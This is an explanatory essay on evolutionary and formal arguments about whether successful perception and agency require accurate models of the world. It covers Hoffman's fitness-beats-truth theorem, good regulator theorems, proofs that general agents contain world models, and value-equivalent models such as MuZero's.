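The theorem covers all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. If there are n possible sensations, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is 78% for 10 sensations and 98% for 100. By definition, Fitness-only picks the sensation with the highest average payoff, so Truth can never beat it and equals it only when both pick the same sensation. Prakash and colleagues count how often that would happen by chance, and it becomes rarer as the number of sensations grows.

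This count treats the two choices as unrelated, which makes sense only if similar states can have arbitrarily different payoffs. If similar states usually have similar payoffs, as they do for the frog, the two strategies will agree more often than the formula implies.

A bigger problem is that the strategy the theorem calls Truth treats the most likely possibility as certain. An animal that accurately estimated the chance of each food and weighed the payoffs by those chances would choose exactly as Fitness-only does. Similarly, an animal can run from a rustle while correctly believing that a predator is unlikely. The theorem therefore favours acting on probabilities over acting on a best guess. It does not compare accurate encodings with inaccurate ones. It is also not evidence that animals have accurate beliefs, because an animal could simply inherit a liking for sensation 2.

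Hoffman draws a much larger conclusion from the theorem, that scientists are wrong to think terms like space, time and shape are suitable for describing objective reality. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* is more careful and assumes that perception involves inferring the state of the objective world. But even on that assumption, it follows only that a creature making such inferences should account for its uncertainty.

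### Objections from Cohen and Anderson

Hoffman often cites an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny like the females. He takes this to show that their perception relies on useful shortcuts and not on the truth. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen replied in 2015 that this conclusion depends on what the beetle's perception is about. The beetle may be correctly perceiving a shiny brown surface, not wrongly perceiving a female, as Martínez summarises the objection in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*.

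The frog's "middling" state may also accurately represent that the water's saltiness is between 25 and 75. If so, it tracks a fact about the water, although a coarse one.

Hoffman and Singh make a claim that would answer Cohen. They argue that perception can make mistakes, and also that its whole vocabulary, including objects and surfaces, may be wrong for describing the world. On this view, the beetle's "surface" would itself be an icon on the desktop. The evolutionary games cannot support such a strong claim, because the modeller stipulates a world of food quantities, and every encoding in the game, including the interface, sorts those quantities into groups. The games can show that some groupings serve a creature better than others, but not that the world contains no quantities.

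The psychologist Barton Anderson raised a different problem in a 2015 commentary, which Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* later drew on. He argued that Hoffman's group had considered only adaptation over generations, when animals also have to adjust their behaviour within a lifetime. A frog that senses only "good water" or "bad water" can tell that it should leave a bad pool, but not whether to head inland or toward the sea. To choose the right direction, it needs an internal state that rises and falls with the salt level. Even a single need, such as keeping the body's salt level steady, can therefore require more than a signal of how well things are going.

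Prakash and colleagues respond to a related worry, that payoffs change over time. They say the theorem applies separately at each moment, because both strategies always face the same payoffs. But whenever the payoffs change, Fitness-only needs new averages, which require either the probability of each state of the world given each sensation or a separate set of inherited preferences for every situation. The reply also fails to answer Anderson's objection. Since the theorem gives both strategies the same encoding, it cannot show whether a good-or-bad encoding would win.

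### Adding more goals

Hoffman and Singh considered creatures with several goals in 2012. Berke and colleagues report that the pair saw "no principled reason why" serving more goals should make perception more accurate, but left the question open until someone had developed detailed models.

Martínez built a model with two payoff functions, inspired by bark beetles. Some of these beetles choose trees by both smell and bark colour. In the model, smell strength runs from 0 to 1, and the best strength is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light trees. The beetle has four internal states for smell and sees bark colour separately.

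When a smell strength of 0.5 is best on every tree, an interface scores 0.67 and the best order-preserving encoding scores 0.48. With two kinds of tree, the order-preserving encoding scores 0.66 and the better of the two interfaces that Martínez describes scores 0.44. The order-preserving encoding does well here because it lets the beetle choose the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones. It scores higher than the interfaces once the best strengths for the two kinds of tree differ by more than about 0.15.

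Some of this advantage comes from how the model handles choice. The beetle with the order-preserving encoding reverses its preferences when the bark changes, while the beetle with the interface pursues the same top-ranked smell on every tree. A fairer comparison would let both beetles adapt their choices to the situation.

Berke and colleagues did this in a larger set of simulations. Their creatures choose among resources numbered from 1 to 11, and each creature's encoding assigns red or green to every number. An encoding counts as veridical if a single cut separates the colours, for example if 1 to 5 are red and 6 to 11 are green. About 99% of the encodings are not veridical at the start. The simulations exclude payoff functions that only rise or only fall along the scale, because the best encoding for those would automatically be veridical.

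Each simulation has 1,000 creatures, which make 100 choices per generation. A creature always knows which payoff function applies and picks the colour with the higher average payoff under it. Its encoding stays the same across all tasks. Creatures that earn more have more offspring, which inherit the encoding with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks and recorded how often the most common encoding at the end was veridical.

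This happened in 8% of the simulations with one task, 12% with 5 tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Most of the creatures facing 2,000 tasks divided the scale almost exactly in the middle.

In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two tasks and varied how much the payoff functions overlapped. When the functions were nearly identical, 10% of the simulations ended with a veridical encoding. The share rose to 91% when the overlap was about a half and to 100% when it was about a tenth. The payoff curves had different shapes in the two sets, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that how much tasks differ can matter more than how many there are. Five tasks drawn at random may add little because several are nearly the same.

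These simulations meet the challenge from Hoffman and Singh, but their standard of accuracy is modest. A creature with only two colours to represent 11 quantities knows very little about any of them. The result also depends on similar quantities having similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly along the scale, Berke and colleagues would expect no encoding to have an advantage.

### Which distinctions does selection preserve?

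In 2026, Dalla Riva proved a theorem that explains both the early and the later results. The model has a finite number of world states, each with a probability π, and a creature with a limited number of internal states. A task assigns a value to every world state. The creature knows the task and its own internal state and estimates the value, and its loss is the square of its error. Its best estimate is the average value of the world states that share that internal state. Each task occurs with a fixed frequency, and the creature has to use the same encoding of world states into internal states for all of them.

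For any two world states v and w, let D(v, w) be the squared difference between their values, averaged over the tasks. Suppose the encoding sorts the world states into groups, with one internal state for each group C. The average loss is then

½ × Σ over groups C of [ 1/π(C) × Σ over v, w in C of π(v) π(w) D(v, w) ]

A pair of states in the same group adds to the loss if any task gives them different values, and no pair can reduce it. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the encoding groups together only states that have the same value in every task. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding ecologically veridical.

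Suppose the frog has two tasks, laying eggs (task A) and avoiding a parasite that lives only in fresher water (task B). The four kinds of pool are equally common.

| | Fresh | Slightly salty | Salty | Very salty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: laying eggs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Task B: avoiding the parasite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Task A alone needs only two internal states, one for the two middle pools and one for fresh and very salty water. This grouping is an interface of the kind Hoffman describes. Task B alone also needs only two states, but it groups the pools differently.

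Now suppose the tasks are equally frequent. If the frog has two internal states and uses the grouping for task A, it makes no errors on that task. On task B, each group contains one pool worth 0 and one worth 1, so the best estimate is ½ and the squared error is ¼. The average squared error over both tasks is therefore ⅛. The grouping for task B does equally well, and no other grouping with two states does better.

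With three internal states, the frog has to merge only one pair of pools, and it can merge the fresh and slightly salty ones, which differ only on task A. The error of ¼ now arises for half of the pools on half of the tasks, so the average loss is 0.0625. With four states the loss is zero. Each task alone needs only two groups, but the two tasks together require the frog to distinguish all four pools.

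Tuning the encoding to the average payoff would not work. The averages for the four pools are 0, ½, 1 and ½, so the frog would merge slightly salty and very salty pools, which differ on both tasks. With three internal states, its loss would be 0.125, twice the minimum. Berke and colleagues make the same point without the mathematics, arguing that the payoff when a creature acts matters to it, not an average over all its goals.

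When internal states are scarce, the best encoding depends on how often each task comes up. If the frog with two states laid eggs 90% of the time, the grouping for task A would have a loss of 0.025 and the grouping for task B a loss of 0.225. The frog would then do best to remain an egg specialist, with poor information about parasites.

A new task can add to the distinctions a creature needs but can never remove one. If a difference affects no task, such as the colour of the mud, the creature can stop perceiving it without doing worse. It may also keep perceiving it, since the theorem includes no penalty for doing so.

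Dalla Riva's standard of accuracy requires an encoding to keep states apart but, unlike that of Berke and colleagues, not to preserve their order. For a frog with three internal states, merging fresh and very salty pools is therefore as good as merging two pools of neighbouring saltiness. Two separate detectors, one for good egg pools and one for parasite-free pools, would also meet this standard. Each is an interface, but together they give a different combination of readings for each of the four pools. A creature with these detectors has all the information it needs for both tasks, but it may lack the single internal quantity, rising with the salt, that Anderson thought it would need.

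The theorem describes the best encoding, which evolution may not reach. Dalla Riva also models a large population with mutation and shows that selection leads to the best encoding that the available mutations can reach. In simulations with 11 world states and 11 internal states, about 63% of the population evolved to distinguish all the states when the tasks made every pair clearly different. When some pairs differed only slightly, almost none did, because selection for those distinctions was too weak to overcome mutation. The number of tasks per generation made little difference.

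Average loss was low in all of these populations, and slightly higher in the one with the most accurate encodings. A system can perform very well without encoding a distinction that hardly affects its performance, so low loss alone is weak evidence that an encoding is complete.

### Does a neural network meet the assumptions?

Dalla Riva notes that the results about the best encoding do not depend on how a system finds it, so they apply to gradient descent as well as to evolution, although showing that gradient descent finds the best encoding would take different mathematics. The central condition is that the best encoding merges only states that are equivalent for every task. This also holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, including log loss. A system trained on reward for its choices is under less pressure to meet this condition, because some errors never change a choice.

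The assumption of a fixed encoding only partly fits networks. After training, a network uses the same parameters for every task, but its internal activity can depend on the task. Most language models process text in order, so a question that comes after a passage cannot affect the internal states already computed for the passage. Those states have to serve any question that might follow. If the question comes first, the model can encode the passage in a way that suits that question alone. Dalla Riva expects such partial flexibility to make the encoding coarser, and a system that could freely re-encode everything for each task would match the situation that Hoffman modelled. The changes that Lampinen and colleagues found in models during role-play suggest that language models have at least some of this flexibility.

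A network's capacity is also finite, but a large network can have vastly more distinct internal states than the frog, so it is less likely to have to merge states of the world that its tasks distinguish. But spare capacity also makes it easier to handle each task separately. Berke and colleagues point out that a creature that can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks could devote a dimension to each task and end up with a set of interfaces. Such a set can be veridical by Dalla Riva's standard, but a network built this way might need further training to use the same information for a new task.

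In the models, every creature also has direct access to the world, since its internal state depends on the actual pool or quantity of food. A language model can distinguish only states of the world that leave different traces in text, however many tasks it has to perform.

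## Must an agent that succeeds at many tasks have learned an accurate model of its world?

A robot can know exactly where it is on an icy ramp but not how likely it is to slide back down. Dalla Riva's theorem concerns only the first kind of knowledge, the ability to tell states of the world apart. To plan ahead, an agent also seems to need a world model, which is internal information from which one could predict the results of its actions.

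The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without any internal picture of the world. Attempts to prove that an agent does need an internal model had begun two decades earlier.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to control some outcome, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a house. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more spread out.

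Suppose a house's heater has two settings. On cold days, the high setting brings the house to 20°C and the low one to 15°C. On mild days, the high setting brings it to 25°C and the low one to 20°C. A controller that always picks the setting for 20°C keeps the entropy of the temperature at zero. If it sometimes chose the high setting on a mild day, the temperature would vary and the entropy would rise.

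The general proof works in the same way. If two actions lead to different outcomes in the same state, the regulator can lower the entropy of the outcomes by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall. If they lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random has no benefit. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in a given state.

This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, because a regulator that always does the same thing also meets the condition. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator, but it contains no information about where the hole is. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, because a controller that keeps a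 house at exactly 5°C all winter produces lower entropy than one that lets the temperature drift between 19°C and 21°C.

The original theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. The blog post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes this assumption. If a regulator has only partial evidence, such as a weather report, the best one without needless randomness responds the same way to any two reports that justify the same probabilities for the weather, as if it had calculated those probabilities. But the post stresses that this result describes the regulator's behaviour and doesn't establish its internal structure.

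### Learning the task after seeing the evidence

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published a stronger version in 2021 that does constrain what a regulator stores. In his version, the regulator sees some evidence, stores a memory of it, and only then receives its task.

Suppose a harbour master reads a weather report, writes a note and throws the report away. If people only ask her whether to launch a dinghy, which is safe when the chance of a gale is below 5%, she can write "yes" or "no". If the owners of larger boats, which are safe at higher chances of a gale, also ask, she has several decisions to make, like the animal facing a predator, and does better to write down the probability.

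Wentworth assumed that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two reports justify different probabilities, the best action differs for at least one task. He also assumed that the regulator always acts optimally and that its memory holds nothing unnecessary. Under these assumptions, the memory must have exactly one state for each set of probabilities that the evidence could justify. This resembles Dalla Riva's result, with states of evidence in place of states of the world.

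The harbour master could store much less if she knew the task in advance, as could a language model that reads the question before the passage. The theorem also assumes a perfect regulator with the smallest possible memory, which is far from any real agent, and it covers only a single decision, not a plan with many steps.

### Finding a probability from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that make mistakes and pursue goals with many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each other state. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of these transition probabilities with limited error.

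A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent has a failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

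Let P be the probability that a robot reaches the top of a ramp when it drives up from the bottom. An experimenter can work out P from the robot's choices without looking inside it. She asks the robot to try the ramp 10 times, returning to the bottom after each try, and offers it two ways to succeed. It can reach the top at most k times, or more than k times. The robot has to commit itself with its first move, for example by turning left for "at most k" and right for "more than k". Each try then succeeds with probability P whatever the robot does, so it should pick the likelier option. If P is 0.3, the chances are:

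| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when the experimenter raises k to 3. Dividing 3 by the 10 tries gives an estimate of 0.3 for P. Any P between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch, so she would need more tries to be more precise.

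The switch reveals the probability that the robot acts on, whether or not that probability is correct. A robot that wrongly took P to be 0.5 would switch at k = 5. But it would then choose "more than 4" when k is 4, which gives it a 15% chance of success instead of 85%. Its failure rate on that goal would be 82%. The assumption that the agent is competent therefore rules out false beliefs.

To get a general bound, suppose there are m tries, let X be the number of successes, and let k* be the value of k at which the agent switches. The agent chooses an option only if its chance is at least 1 − d times that of the other. It follows that the events X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* each have a probability of at least

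(1 − d) / (2 − d)

For a perfect agent this is one half, which makes k* the median number of successes. For other agents, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average, shows that k* is within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − d)) of the average, mP. Each try adds two subgoals and the first move adds one, so the depth is n = 2m + 1. Dividing by m then gives

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

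The experimenter can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome. The proof only requires the agent to be good at the fairly small set of goals that the experimenter uses.

### How accurate the model has to be

For a perfect agent facing goals of depth 51, or 25 tries, the bound on the error is 0.1 when P is 0.5. This is cautious, since a perfect agent's switch would give P to within about 0.02.

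Agents that usually fail can still have accurate models. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.32, which is too loose to be much use, but at depth 501 it is 0.1 again. A goal of depth 501 involves 250 tries. If P is 0.5, the chance of more than 150 successes is below one in a thousand, so an agent that chose to aim for that would not do even a tenth as well as the best possible agent.

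Rare events are much harder to estimate. When P is 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, which is larger than P. This is because no successes in 25 tries is by far the most likely result, so a perfect agent chooses "at most k" for every k, as does an agent that thinks the event is impossible. Guaranteeing an estimate within a tenth of P's true value would require goals of depth about 20,000, compared with about 200 when P is 0.5. A rare event, such as the robot falling off the ramp, may matter far more to the robot's owner than it does for success at these goals.

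Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could have up to five outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the outcome probabilities from the agents' choices. With the longest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good on average.

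Lengthening the goals reduced the error much less once they were fairly long. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 to 0.034 as the goal-depth setting rose from 10 to 50, but only to 0.031 at 600. The remaining error is about what one would expect from the agents' limited experience, since 10,000 steps give an average of only 100 tries for each combination of state and action. The method had probably recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. The experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices. But because these agents were built to estimate the probabilities and plan with them, it does not test whether an agent built without a model develops one.

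### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may need no world model at all. Suppose a robot must achieve any goal with its next move, and it has two ramps to choose from. It has to know which ramp is better, but it would make the same choice whether their chances of success were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

Richens and colleagues proved a more general result. If the chance of each outcome in a given state is the same whichever action the agent takes, then every pattern of choices is perfect, whatever those chances are. An observer who sees only a perfect short-sighted agent's choices therefore can't rule out any value of P.

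The theorem is about agents that choose actions, so it doesn't imply that a language model needs no world model just because it predicts one word at a time. In pre-training, a language model outputs probabilities, and log loss penalises inaccurate ones even for a single word.

### New goals and changed environments

In the theorem, the agent faces new goals in an environment that never changes. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, meaning one that represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

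Suppose a siren sounds whenever a drawbridge is up. A robot that knows how often the two occur together, and what usually follows, can plan any journey through the town without knowing whether the rising bridge sets off the siren or the siren's signal raises the bridge. Then a technician disconnects the siren. Silence still means that the bridge is down if the signal used to raise it, but not if the bridge used to set off the siren. The old frequencies are the same in both cases, so a robot that knows only those frequencies can't tell whether to take a route over the bridge.

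Giving the robot more errands in the same town would not help it here, but training it in towns where sirens sometimes break could help. Training on varied tasks therefore favours different knowledge from training in varied environments, and a system can have a lot of one kind of knowledge and little of the other.

The 2024 theorem also assumes more. Richens and colleagues remark that, given that theorem, assuming an agent performs well when someone intervenes on its environment amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. The hard part is then finding out whether an agent performs well after such interventions.

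### Averages and near coin flips

A real agent may be excellent at most goals and hopeless at a few, and it may act partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows for both by limiting only the agent's average regret, measured as a proportion of the best achievable success rate. He treats each goal as a bet on one of two outcomes. If the likelier outcome has a probability of ½ + m, and the agent bets on the other one with probability w, its regret is

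w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If an event has a 90% chance, m is 0.4 and the regret is about 0.89w, so an agent with a regret of 5% bets the wrong way less than 6% of the time. But if the event has a 51% chance, an agent that bets the wrong way every time has a regret of only about 4%. An agent can therefore perform well while consistently misjudging which outcome is more likely, but only when the chances are close to even.

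From this, Nayebi derives a limit on the average error of the recovered probabilities. Part of this limit shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink. An average regret of 2% allows an average error of about 0.02, however long the goals are. Richens and colleagues' guarantee has no such part, because it requires the agent to meet the standard on every goal.

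In a large world, an average error of 0.02 may be only weak evidence that an agent's model is accurate. If there are 1,000 states, the probabilities of moving to each of them average 0.001, so an estimate of zero for every transition would have an average error of just 0.001. An agent that always chose "at most k" would also have a very low average regret, because that answer is right for most transitions. Average performance is informative only if the tests include enough cases where always giving the same answer fails. Nayebi recognises this later in his analysis, where he excludes tests on which one answer is almost always right.

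These choices can reveal what would probably happen if the agent took a given action, but Nayebi also shows that they can't, in general, reveal counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a past occasion. Suppose a robot can leave a building by either of two doors, and each is wet half the time. A hidden coin toss might decide whether both doors are wet or both are dry, or it might decide which one of them is wet. If the robot leaves by the left door and stays dry, it would also have stayed dry on the right in the first case but not in the second. Each door has the same chance of being wet in both cases, so the robot could believe either one and still perform perfectly on every goal of this kind.

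### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it sees only part of its environment, and Nayebi answers in terms of what it must remember. Suppose two robots are looking at the same closed garage door, but the first saw a car drive in and the second saw it drive out. The chance that the car is inside is 90% for the first robot and 10% for the second. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish these histories has to bet the same way after both, so its average regret across the two is at least 44%. To do better, it has to remember something that tells the two histories apart.

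This requires the robot to know which outcome is likelier, but not how likely it is. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices between an event and its opposite can leave the probability unknown. He then adds bets in which the agent chooses between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Someone who prefers the event to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one evidently gives it a probability between the two. If there are K lotteries with evenly spaced chances, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

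2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises that limit to 0.15. This suggests that varied stakes, like long-term goals, can make an agent learn probabilities. Both work by forcing the agent to make fine comparisons, and varied stakes can do so even in a single decision.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original method more directly by allowing agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For 25 tries, a P of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.4, the limit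 on the error is about 0.28, compared with 0.13 for an agent that never randomises.

Cifuentes's result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the ramp and try it often enough, whether or not it notices. Its only real decision is the bet it makes at the start, and to bet correctly it must act on the correct probability. He points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

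A blind robot could learn how the ramp behaves if, during training, somebody else watched the ramp and rewarded the robot according to what really happened. The theorem doesn't explain how the robot learns this, because it assumes that the robot already bets well. If the goals refer only to what the robot itself observes, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing the true probabilities. A language model trained only to predict text is closer to this case.

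### Is a recoverable model a belief?

These theorems show that an observer could work out how the world behaves by studying what a capable agent does. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows.

Thobani's objection to the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, a more rigorous relative from control engineering, gives a reason for caution here. Under the internal model principle, a controller counts as containing a model of its surroundings if its states match theirs one to one and each of its states determines the next. Thobani argues that a rock can meet this standard. Suppose the waves on a beach alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, and a low one drags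 it to the seabed. The rock also emits radiation in a regular pattern, which serves as a clock. From the rock's position and the time, one can calculate the height of the current wave. But the rock doesn't predict anything, and the person who matches its states to the waves has to know about the waves already.

Thobani concludes that a real model has to make predictions that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The method of Richens and colleagues avoids part of his objection. Their experimenter follows the same procedure for every agent and environment and doesn't need to know P in advance, so the information must come from the agent. The method doesn't settle whether the agent uses a prediction of P to make its choices.

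*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) treats beliefs as something an observer attributes. Suppose a robot and its surroundings, once started in the right way, always stay within some acceptable set of conditions. For each internal state of the robot, the observer lists the states of the surroundings that can occur with it, and treats that list as what the robot believes is possible. The paper proves that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the robot acts and receives new information, much as a reasonable person's would, although the robot may forget some of what it could have inferred.

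Every successful regulator has beliefs in this sense, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer always attributes the same belief to it. That belief may involve an accurate and very detailed model of the building, but the observer supplies all the detail. A detective's internal states change with every clue, and the observer attributes a shorter list of suspects to each new state until only one suspect remains. Virgo and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish trivial models from substantial ones, though they do not yet have a precise measure of the difference. When an observer uses her own knowledge of a system's surroundings to attribute beliefs to it, the accuracy of those beliefs therefore does not show that the system has learned an accurate model.

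On the functional definition, a belief has to guide outputs across many situations. Suppose a robot stores a table of the right first move for every bet on the ramp. An experimenter could recover P from this table, but the robot would have no single state that represents P, only separate habits that happen to be consistent with each other. If an engineer changed the entry for k = 3, the robot would still give the same answer for k = 4.

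Such a table is practical for the few goals the experimenter uses, but not for all the goals an agent might face. Cifuentes calculates that even with 20 states, 5 actions, a depth of 5 and a choice between just two series of subgoals, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible goals. No physical system could store a separate answer for each. An agent that did well on all of them, or on a fair sample it had never met, would have to work out its answers from something much more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. So although the proof that a model is recoverable needs only a few goals, the case for calling that model a belief depends on success at a huge number of them.

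For the robot's belief to track the truth, its estimate must also be one that would have been lower if the ramp were icier. The theorem implies that any robot competent on the icier ramp would act on a lower estimate, but not that this robot would be competent there. A robot that learned by trying the ramp would probably have learned the lower probability. If its designer had guessed the figure and happened to be right, the robot would have the same model and the same perfect record on the actual ramp, but its belief wouldn't track how icy the ramp is.

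### From broad competence to broad training

All these results assume an agent that already succeeds, so they do not show that training on many tasks will produce one. Richens and colleagues suggest that it might, because an agent that reduces its failures across varied training tasks may have to learn an implicit world model, which could then help it with new tasks. This is plausible, but it depends on whether training produces a world model or a large set of habits that work about as well on the training tasks, and the theorems do not describe the training process.

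The kind of task matters as well as the number, because a few tasks that depend closely on a fact can require more accurate knowledge of it than a vast number that hardly involve it. A million deliveries along a flat road reveal nothing about the ramp. But Cifuentes shows that an experimenter can find P with a modest number of simple bets, such as whether the robot will reach the top on one try or fail several times in a row. If the robot would rather bet on three straight failures than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on four straight failures, P must be between about 0.28 and 0.32.

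Broad training can also fail to produce broad competence. Richens and colleagues point out that if a model is necessary for general success, then general success is at least as hard as learning the model. If the world is too complicated or unpredictable to model, training on more varied tasks won't produce an agent that does well at all of them. Developers may instead get an agent that does well at common, short tasks and fails at long ones. The theorems guarantee little about that agent's beliefs.

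The environments in the proofs are also simpler than real ones, with a finite number of states and probabilities that never change. Richens and colleagues expect agents in environments that are hard to model in advance to need some learning while they operate, and the speed of that learning is limited by how quickly they can try things.

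## How inaccurate can a system's beliefs be while it still succeeds?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs roughly correct probabilities to do well at every goal up to a certain length. Most systems face a much narrower test. The owner of a delivery robot may judge it only by how many parcels it delivers, and the robot can deliver many parcels even if its beliefs about the town are quite inaccurate.

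### A false model with the right value

Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to state 1, worth 0, or state 2, worth 10, so its average value is 5. A model that predicts the action will always lead to state 3, worth 5, gives the same value. Its prediction is always wrong, but an agent using the model will still correctly choose the action over a certain payoff of 4.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such a model value equivalent to the environment. Their definition starts from the calculation that a planner makes when it looks one step ahead. Given a policy π and a function v for the worth of each state, the planner works out the worth of being in state s as

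T_π v(s) = the average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here a is the action the policy chooses, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if this calculation gives the same result with the model as with the real environment, for every policy and function in the set. The model can be wrong about everything else.

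Now give the agent a second goal, which pays 1 in state 3 and nothing elsewhere. The action is really worth 0 for this goal, but the false model values it at 1. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that a model gives to the three states. To get both values right, it needs

- 10p₂ + 5p₃ = 5
- p₃ = 0

The probabilities must also add up to 1, so the only solution is the true probabilities, ½, ½ and 0. With the first goal alone, p₃ could be anything from 0 to 1, as long as the model split the remainder evenly between states 1 and 2.

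Some new goals would not have exposed the false model's error. For example, a goal that pays 10 in state 1, nothing in state 2 and 5 in state 3 reverses the agent's original preferences, but the true model and the false one both still give the action a value of 5, because each new payoff is 10 minus the old one. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a function to the set does not change which models are acceptable if that function is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. A goal that pays only in states originally worth at least 8 would expose the error, because the action reaches such a state half the time and the false model predicts that it never will.

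As the number of policies and functions grows, the set of acceptable models shrinks until only the true one is left. If each transition probability could be anything, then to reach that point the agent needs about as many independent functions as there are states, and policies that together try every action. This is manageable with 20 states but impractical with a million, unless something else already rules out most of the false models, such as the same physics applying everywhere.

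### Many policies, one reward

The functions in this result can be any functions, but in practice an agent mostly uses value functions, which give the total future reward that a policy would really earn from each state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that many wrong models can get the value function of every possible policy right. An agent that plans with any of these models will still find the best policy.

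Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for moving parcels, and the colour of the ceiling lights never affects the parcels, whatever the robot does. A model in which the lights are always green still gives the right value for every policy. Also rewarding the robot for reporting broken lights would expose the error. Trying many behaviours for one reward is therefore a poor substitute for having several goals.

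An inaccurate model can even be the better choice. When Grimm and colleagues limited the size of their models, those trained to get values right led to better decisions than those trained to predict every transition, especially under the tightest limits. The tasks were small, such as finding a way through four rooms or balancing a pole on a cart. A small model trained to predict everything may use some of its limited capacity on details that don't affect its decisions.

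### What MuZero learned

MuZero, a program DeepMind published in 2020, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi and also played Atari video games. It plans with a model it learns for itself. DeepMind trained this model to predict rewards, values and the program's own choice of moves, but not what the board or screen will look like. Grimm and colleagues show that, with some simplifications, this amounts to training for value equivalence.

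In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft landing game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward that each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the actual reward. The predictions were very accurate for the first few steps but got worse over longer series, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training had covered.

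He et al. also ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) by how likely the agent was to take it, and found that the model's errors were larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent with such a model can't find the better policy by planning more, because the model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

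The agents played well anyway, partly because MuZero also learns to guess good moves quickly, and these guesses steer its search. When He and colleagues made the agents search with the learned model alone, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guesses had kept the agents to the kinds of action for which their models were fairly accurate, so most of the false predictions did no harm.

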